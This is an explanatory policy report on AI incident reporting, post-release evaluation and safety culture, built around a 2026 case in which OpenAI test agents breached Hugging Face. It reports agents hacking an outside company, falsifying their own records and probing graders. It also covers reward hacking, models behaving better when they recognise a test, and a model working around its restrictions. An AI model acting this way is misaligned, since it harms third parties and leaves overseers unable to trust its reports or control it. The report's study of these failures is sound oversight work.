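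This is a problem for the Forum's preference for voluntary sharing. OpenAI was already party to the information-sharing agreement that Forum members signed in March 2025, but a company cannot warn others about something its responsible leaders have not recognised.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the breach to its agents only on 20 July, after a new internal alert, when the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. By then, agents had also gained extensive access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the tests, informed Hugging Face and told the public on 21 July.

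### What the inquiries found and left open

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour. Their three investigators spent six days at the company over three visits and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. The incident shows that such evidence can be hard to preserve. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out. At least 7% of the records contained small falsifications that agents had made as experiments, and parts of many other records were missing.

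The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal the solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but had concluded from a published paper that a checker would read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not using such a checker, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Storing the solutions more securely would remove much of the temptation if OpenAI's description is right, but would do little if the investigators are right, in which case removing the impossible tasks would help more.

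Both reports treat those tasks as an important cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that had been solved. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. When it reviewed training, it found that the main model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for exploring systems it should have left alone, and that this behaviour had become more frequent during one training run.

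That last finding comes from OpenAI alone. The outside investigators had agreed to answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they acted and reasoned between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. The outside inquiry therefore covered one step of the learning loop in depth and very little of the rest.

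Even within that scope, the investigators could not run experiments on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. This was a sensible containment measure, but it prevented them from changing one condition at a time to see whether the behaviour went away. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

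Readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for these terms. One argued that the inquiry was not independent at all, since OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return with more data when the first batch proved inadequate. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say they mentioned every important redaction. They also admit that, while drafting, they were aware that too harsh a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders. Transport accident investigators do not have this worry, because an airline cannot refuse the next investigation.

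OpenAI now plans to isolate its tests more strictly and to have other AI systems read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If staff receive a serious warning and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after learning of this incident, so detecting it is weak evidence that they would detect the next one. The alert on 27 June reached the right people, who decided to let the run continue. Whether staff will now decide differently depends partly on the new escalation rules, which OpenAI was still writing in August.

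### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers that break the reporting rules can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

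The law's definitions suggest why. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, legislators narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. The Act also counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. One category does not require injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to falsify their own records, but OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool people rather than automated graders. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether this behavior fits that category.

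California also requires large developers to send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. These assessments cover what might happen, so a company could file one in good faith without describing an event like the compromise OpenAI discovered on 5 July.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", a term that Wei and Heim find somewhat ambiguous. They like the Act's provision for a quick first report that the company completes later, since nobody can explain a complicated AI failure in a few days. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, which California's rules did not require it to report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. But the EU rules don't make developers routinely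 share the lessons of such an incident with the rest of the industry, or require an outside investigation. The only outside investigation of the breach took place because OpenAI chose to invite it.

### Would GovAI's proposals have helped?

The first two of GovAI's seven recommendations are to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The second is essential for cases like this one, because the breach began in an internal test and mainly involved a model OpenAI never intended to release.

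The near-miss rule would have helped only if it applied early enough. Under California's 15-day limit, a report on the compromise found on 5 July would have been due on 20 July, a week after the breach ended. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. Only a report on the observations of late May would have come in time, around 10 June. But a rule broad enough to cover those observations would also produce many trivial reports, since OpenAI says all leading models sometimes cheat on their tasks. This supports the Forum's warning that important reports could get lost among trivial ones. It might be better to require a report whenever an agent crosses a network boundary or takes control of a system without permission, whether or not anyone is harmed. Writing even a late report would have forced someone senior at OpenAI to find out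 what the agents were doing.

The case most strongly supports GovAI's third recommendation, mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Although OpenAI cooperated extensively, the outside inquiry could not examine the training, safeguards or repairs. An investigator with legal authority could have set its own questions. GovAI also wants regulators to specify which data developers must preserve. Here, a useful rule would have required a secure copy of the model that investigators could run and the exact times of agents' actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available.

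GovAI calls for more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it and the organisation running that agent (agent attribution). Hugging Face had to investigate an attacker it could not identify, and OpenAI realised it was involved four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. Better attribution would probably have shortened that delay, but it would not have prevented the break-in.

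The sixth recommendation is to try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. The case provides little evidence about whether this would work. OpenAI disclosed its role without such protection, but Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so the connection might have become known anyway. A company would have more reason to stay silent if it were confident that nobody else would find out.

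Finally, GovAI would make developers plan their repairs, have someone follow up to see that they carry them out, and ensure that the rest of the industry learns the lessons. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July shows why the follow-up is needed and why it should include another attempt to provoke the same behaviour. The repair failed, but it would have passed an inspection that checked only whether the company had made it.

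### Liability, under-reporting and secrecy

Companies have good reason to fear that their incident reports will be used against them. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. But a company that accidentally attacks another should not escape responsibility by reporting it. Aviation protects the report but not the conduct, so a court or regulator can still act on evidence it obtains elsewhere. A safe harbour would also need GovAI's preservation rule, because firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, as Wei and Heim note, which would leave investigators with little to examine.

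No reporting law will bring in every incident. Fines can deter developers from withholding reports only if someone can discover the omission, so it helps to collect reports from several groups. Employees may know about a failure their managers have missed, and victims, like Hugging Face, may notice damage before the developer does. In an earlier, longer version of their study, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers. California has a public hotline alongside its rules for developers, though a hotline is of limited use for events that only people inside a company see.

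A detailed account of an AI break-in could also help the next attacker or expose trade secrets. OpenAI let the outside investigators publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. The usual remedy is to give different readers different amounts of detail. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July so that the maker could repair it, while the public could wait for the technical details. A regulator or investigating board could likewise see the whole record in confidence and publish the causes without explaining how to repeat the attack. The public would then depend on the investigator's judgement about what to leave out, which is another reason the company under investigation shouldn't choose the investigator or have the last word on redactions.

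### Research that would make incidents more informative

METR wants companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal as an inquiry into the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic has had similar incidents in its own tests, so the lessons may apply beyond OpenAI.

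Causal analysis is the most urgent part of this research. The breach had at least five plausible causes: impossible tasks, very long runs, a history of rewards for cheating, the message board, and the absence of the usual safeguards. To tell which mattered most, researchers would need to rerun the tests in a secure environment, changing one factor at a time. OpenAI has begun to do this with an evaluation it built from the incident. In preliminary experiments, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding infrastructure when given the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. This is encouraging for customers, but it does not explain why the models behave so differently without those instructions. Interpretability research might help explain the difference, so funding it could serve people on either side of the debate about solving alignment. Researchers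 also need AI systems they can trust to read the logs. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits in six days and still doubted some of the analysis.

Attribution requires research as well as regulation. A developer's identifying label is of little use if it disappears when an agent acts through somebody else's account, as these agents did. Investigators also need to know which agent inside a company did what. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to the shared service, so Wijk and colleagues had to match messages on the board to the records of individual agents.

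People also need to know how often failures occur, both to set priorities and, where the evidence allows, to use near misses to estimate the risk of disasters. This requires counting both the incidents and the runs in which one could have happened. It can be unclear, though, what counts as one incident. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them. But one agent started the board and the others joined it, so this was closer to a single failure that spread than to 1,200 independent ones.

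Overlapping reports can help researchers estimate how many cases everyone has missed. Suppose a developer's monitors find 80 cases of agents breaking out of their tests in a year, outside investigators find 50, and 40 cases appear on both lists. The monitors caught 40 of the investigators' 50 cases, or 80%. If they caught 80% of all cases, there were about 100 in total, and about 10 are on neither list. The calculation assumes that a case the monitors miss is no harder for the investigators to find. Agents that hide their activity well would probably evade both groups, so the true total would be higher.

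## Why keep evaluating a model after it has passed its tests?

Developers test a model before release to catch failures that could cause harm. They measure what it can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, and how it tends to behave, such as whether it lies or exceeds its instructions. If the results worry them, they can add safeguards and test again. But a pass applies only to the version they tested, with the tools and instructions it had on the day of the test.

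### What a single round of testing misses

A test just before release can come too late, because employees often use a model well before the public does. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* points out that some internal versions lack the safeguards of the released product, and that models increasingly help to build their successors. Company rules don't always cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, but it applies to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

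The released version may also differ from the one the testers saw. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

After release, the developer may connect the model to new tools. Suppose a model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a document it is summarising. If it can only write text, the result is a bad summary. Once it can send email, it could send a customer's files to a stranger because of the same fault.

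New users find new ways to use a model, and testers can't try them all. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real situations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the example of a user who gradually changes the context until the model provides information it would have refused at the start. Testing becomes less accurate as evaluators move from a model on its own to a model with tools, and then to several agents working together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step adds sources of variation to the result.

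People also get better at drawing abilities out of a model that has not changed, by finding better prompts or writing software that lets the model plan and check its own work. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) conclude that a test can only give a lower bound on the risk, since testers cannot always bring out a model's full abilities. They want companies to test each model with and without its safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have dangerous abilities that people could use if they found a way past the refusals.

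In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that testers have thought of every serious threat and have drawn out the model's abilities. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. A written list would still be useful after release, because people could use it to identify which changes make an old result unreliable.

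### Models that recognise a test

Testing is informative only if a model behaves in tests much as it does in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that this may stop being true of advanced systems, which could change their behaviour because they expect to be evaluated.

Models already remark on being tested. In one test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for scheming in AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned in 33% of runs that it was being evaluated, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*. The rate depends heavily on the test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), described a rise in this rate from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in an experimental model. Harmful covert behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it.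 Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar effect when researchers suppressed its internal signs of being tested.

It is harder to tell whether a repair has worked if the model can recognise tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training reduced how often its o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautions that part of the apparent improvement may come from models getting better at recognising tests.

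A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in actual use. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

Continuous evaluation has to do more than repeat the original tests. In *Evaluation Awareness*, Joe O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators better access and strengthening safeguards after release. Monitoring real use helps because it shows how a model behaves when it correctly believes it is in real use. A model that expected monitoring could still hide its behaviour, so someone also has to test whether the monitors would notice.

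### What happens after a medicine is approved

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind US Food and Drug Administration approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 2,000, there is about a 61% chance that a trial of 1,000 people will include no such case. If a million people later take the drug, about 500 will be seriously harmed.

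*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, new safety problems led to official action on 71 of them, or 32%. There were 123 such actions: 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Half of the affected drugs had their first action more than 4.2 years after approval.

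In most of these cases, doctors could go on prescribing the drug with a better idea of its dangers, so the figures don't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. The FDA also expects to learn more after approval. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, 97 of the 110 new drugs the agency approved between 2009 and 2012 came with at least one required follow-up study.

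Downing and colleagues also found that safety actions were about twice as frequent for drugs given accelerated approval, which can rest on less complete evidence. This is a reason to watch a product more closely when it reaches the market on limited evidence, as new AI models do. It doesn't prove that haste caused the problems, since drugs on the accelerated route differ from others, and the study also found fewer safety actions among drugs reviewed in under 200 days.

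AI differs from drugs in ways that mostly make it harder to manage. A developer can change a model's instructions or tools overnight, while a drug's ingredients stay the same. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Four years is far too long to wait for a first warning about AI, since developers often replace a model within a year. But developers can record much of what a model does and look for problems within hours, while a drug regulator often has to wait for doctors to notice and report them.

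### How continuous evaluation works

In a staged release, a developer first gives the model to a small group, perhaps its own staff, and watches for problems before letting more people use it. This limits the damage from a failure that the tests missed. It works best if the developer decides beforehand which results would stop the expansion, because a team with a launch date has an incentive to explain away a bad result.

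Monitoring continues as more people use the model. Software, often including another AI model, checks what the model does and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Checking individual answers may be enough for a chatbot. But an agent that works for days can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable, so its monitor has to follow the whole series.

Developers can also replay past failures by reconstructing the situation in which a model went wrong and testing a new model or monitor on it. Software engineers do much the same when they turn every bug they fix into a permanent test. A reconstruction of real work may also be harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented scenario.

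Repeating every test every day would cost too much, so developers need triggers for retesting. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model surpasses the previous best on general benchmarks, whether during training or in use. It also suggests retesting after a significant change to the system, such as adding web search or letting customers train the model on their own data. Its other trigger is progress elsewhere, such as new agent software that makes existing models more capable, so developers need to monitor more than their own products.

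### OpenAI's long-running model

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes using most of these methods on a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. After the model had passed through OpenAI's existing evaluations, a limited group of staff began using it under monitoring and saw failures that the evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Some of its actions looked harmless individually but added up to something nobody would have approved.

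OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the work until the user has looked at it, and made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

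The account is good evidence that one round of testing is not enough, as OpenAI had little reason to invent failures in its own evaluations. It is weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because OpenAI does not give the number of situations it replayed or the share of bad actions it caught. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because of imperfect reconstructions. The severity ratings deserve an outside check too, since one example OpenAI rates as low-severity would count as a near miss in most industries. The model issued a command that could have shut down all the work it had permission to stop on a machine, and nothing happened because the command timed out.

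The designers already knew which failures to catch, as with the monitoring OpenAI planned after the Hugging Face breach. A harder test would keep some of the failures secret from them. For example, a company with 20 recorded failures could show 12 to the team building the monitor, then test the monitor on the other eight.

OpenAI takes the episode as support for iterative deployment. Someone who wants alignment solved first could reply that the company learned how the model would behave only by letting it act. Limited use kept the consequences small this time, but only because the model couldn't do much damage before somebody intervened. On the day the account appeared, OpenAI discovered that agents in a separate set of tests had broken into Hugging Face.

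From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, and they found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

### The case for evaluators inside the company

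METR and Redwood's review was a trial of embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside an AI company with access to its models, records and staff. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, when a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that safety depends as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, including whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert. Testing the model alone reveals little about these procedures, and may reveal little about the model if it recognises the test.

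Apollo benefits if companies accept this argument, since it wants to do the work. But OpenAI's two cases from that summer support the argument. Both began inside the company, so even an excellent test of a finished product would have come after the damage.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo lists four claims it thinks developers must be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for undermining their control, that strong tests could not provoke it into doing so, that it never tried during internal use, and that somebody would have noticed if it had reasoned about trying. An evaluator with access only to the finished model could investigate the second claim, but the others require records of training, internal use and monitoring.

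In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate and no payment that depends on their findings. They call for several evaluating organisations with different expertise, open publication with only limited redactions, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. They also want evaluators to have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

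Anthropic's first choice already conflicts with one of these conditions. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. Accenture may still do careful work, but if it published something damaging, it would risk that joint business as well as the evaluation contract.

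### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. It linked the agreements to the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House, under which OpenAI had agreed to independent assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected the published terms.

| Group | What it will examine | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
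| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests and monitors missed | One training run; a broader review of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
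| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo will write two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

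These terms improve on that summer's pilot, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least be able to tell where evidence is missing. But OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo itself on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can describe the effect of missing information only if it knows the information is missing.

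Critics mainly complain that this access falls short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She explained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also think the company is retreating from its promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after what the company had pledged. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing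 OpenAI, and the dismissed researchers may have grievances of their own, but the published terms support what they say about access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A short pilot is a reasonable way to learn how to give outsiders access to sensitive systems. The limited scope of the assessments is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four groups has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will look at internal use, but nobody is assigned to check, for example, whether managers overruled a warning so that a project would stay on schedule.

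### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Better access will achieve little if companies ignore the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, looks for evidence that companies respond to them. Stephen Casper, who had signed the evaluators' open letter, and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation groups, covering March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models, of which 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company.

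The study counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the fault would look the same as one that ignored it, so the study can't establish that companies did nothing in those 154 cases. OpenAI's repairs after the METR and Redwood review could easily have gone unrecorded if the reviewers had not published a summary.

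Even on the most generous interpretation, outsiders usually can't tell whether anybody dealt with a serious finding. Policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings the authors examined, and only one of those through binding action. The authors suggest adopting the kind of formal procedures that oversight bodies in sectors such as food, energy and transport use to get a response and check the repair. Embedded evaluators could do some of this if their agreements let them retest a fault after the company reports fixing it.

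### What continuous evaluation costs

Monitoring real use means reading people's conversations with a model, which may include medical questions, unreleased software or private letters. Automated monitors can reduce how many conversations people see, but somebody has to examine the worrying ones. The open letter's exception for customer data protects users, but even a well-placed evaluator may then have to rely on the company's summary of what happened in use.

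Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. During the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the METR and Redwood researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret as well, because if a developer sees them, the next model may learn the answers in training, which would make the test worthless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that both sides need protection.

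Cryptography and secure hardware can keep some evaluations confidential. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that, under another arrangement, Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. These methods work well when the evaluator has a fixed list of questions. They help much less with the open-ended work of an embedded evaluator, who may need to read training records and follow up on something an engineer mentioned. For that kind of work, Apollo Research suggests that a trusted outsider could review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. The public would then depend on the outsider's independence, as it does with incident investigations.

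Funding has to last as long as the model runs, and even the short inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was expensive. Safeguards also slow people down, and OpenAI has had to keep adjusting its new monitor because the first version interrupted staff too often. Apollo argues that outside groups could save money by having the same specialists work with several developers, which would require more than one company to give them access.

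Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the amount of scrutiny would depend on what donors will pay for. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability or a company tries a new kind of safeguard. Focusing on those cases is sensible because specialists are scarce. But OpenAI's long-running model went wrong while the company's own staff were using it for ordinary work, so a developer that saves money on specialist reviews still needs routine monitoring wherever its models are in use.

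## Can a company's capacity for safety be built and measured?

An alert from a monitor is useful only if somebody stops the work. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, on-call staff investigated an alert from those tests and let them continue. Decisions like this depend partly on a company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine whether it puts safety first when safety conflicts with speed or profit. They also depend on its organisational capacity, meaning the staff, authority, procedures and tools it needs to notice danger and act on it.

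### Where the idea of safety culture came from

The term "safety culture" comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's 1986 report on the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant that April. In 1991, the group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety the attention it deserves as an overriding priority.

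The group at first mostly blamed the plant's operators, who had disabled safety systems to run a test. In 1992, after learning more about the reactor's design, it revised this account. The design made a sudden surge of power possible, and nobody had properly warned the operators. The group now traced the accident to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. By the same reasoning, an inquiry into the 27 June alert should look beyond the staff on call to the people who designed the tests and decided what those staff needed to know.

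In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study why some organisations run dangerous technology with so few accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described five habits of such organisations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Staff treat small failures as possible signs of larger ones and distrust simple explanations. Leaders stay closely informed about front-line work, everyone practises recovering from mistakes, and in an emergency whoever knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank.

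In one story from this research, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until somebody found the tool. The next day, they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

The researchers chose these organisations for their good records and had no comparison group of less successful ones, so it is hard to tell which habits made the difference. A good record can also hide near misses. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan documented a series of them in the American nuclear weapons command, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Carriers also have advantages that AI companies lack. Their crews rehearse the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, and carriers don't lose customers when they stop operations.

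### What a company can pay for

A company can pay for safety capacity, though it can't buy a culture directly. The simplest step is to hire safety staff, but they need time and computing power to look for problems nobody has assigned to them. Incident response teams need people on call who understand AI agents, since someone trained only in ordinary IT may see that a server crashed but miss the reason. Executives can also give named people the authority to stop a training run or a release. The company gives up little until they use that authority, and then it has to accept the delay.

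Protected channels for dissent let employees raise a concern with someone other than the manager responsible for the problem, without risking their jobs or shares. If the head of safety also reports independently to the board, the directors can hear about a danger even when the chief executive wants to launch.

Companies can create all of these on paper and still leave them weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index's reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

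Governments can require some of this capacity. In 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California requiring an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Politico reporting cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee did not prevent the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

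### Do culture and capacity prevent accidents?

Most of the statistical evidence concerns "safety climate", which is how much workers think their employer prioritizes safety. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and compare the answers with accident records. Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) conducted a meta-analysis of 90 workplace safety studies. When answers were averaged within each work group, climate had a correlation of about −0.39 with accidents and injuries, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. For individual workers' answers, the correlation was only about −0.14. A group's shared view therefore seems more informative than one worker's opinion, but even group averages account for only about 15% of the variation in accidents.

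Injuries also affect an organisation's safety climate, because people who have seen a colleague get hurt think less of their employer's commitment to safety. In a second meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. They also found that the most reliable predictor of injuries was whether workers thought managers were committed to safety.

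The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows in more detail how an organisation can fail. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing in orbit, but managers obtained none. On 1 February, the damaged wing failed during re-entry and all seven astronauts died. The accident board found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable images. Because the earlier flights had returned safely, managers had come to treat foam as a maintenance problem.

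The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Miles Brundage had a similar worry about the burden of proof at OpenAI. The board also found that NASA lacked capacity for safety. The headquarters safety office that NASA set up after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no direct authority over the shuttle programme, and many safety staff depended on that programme for their funding. The board recommended a technical authority with its own budget and the power to decide whether a shuttle was fit to launch.

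Columbia is a single case, and investigators who know the outcome can easily find warnings. But much of what happened would be familiar at an AI company. People working to a deadline had to interpret a strange result, and they had seen similar results before without serious harm. Models also cheat often, so staff could come to see cheating as routine, much as NASA's managers saw foam strikes.

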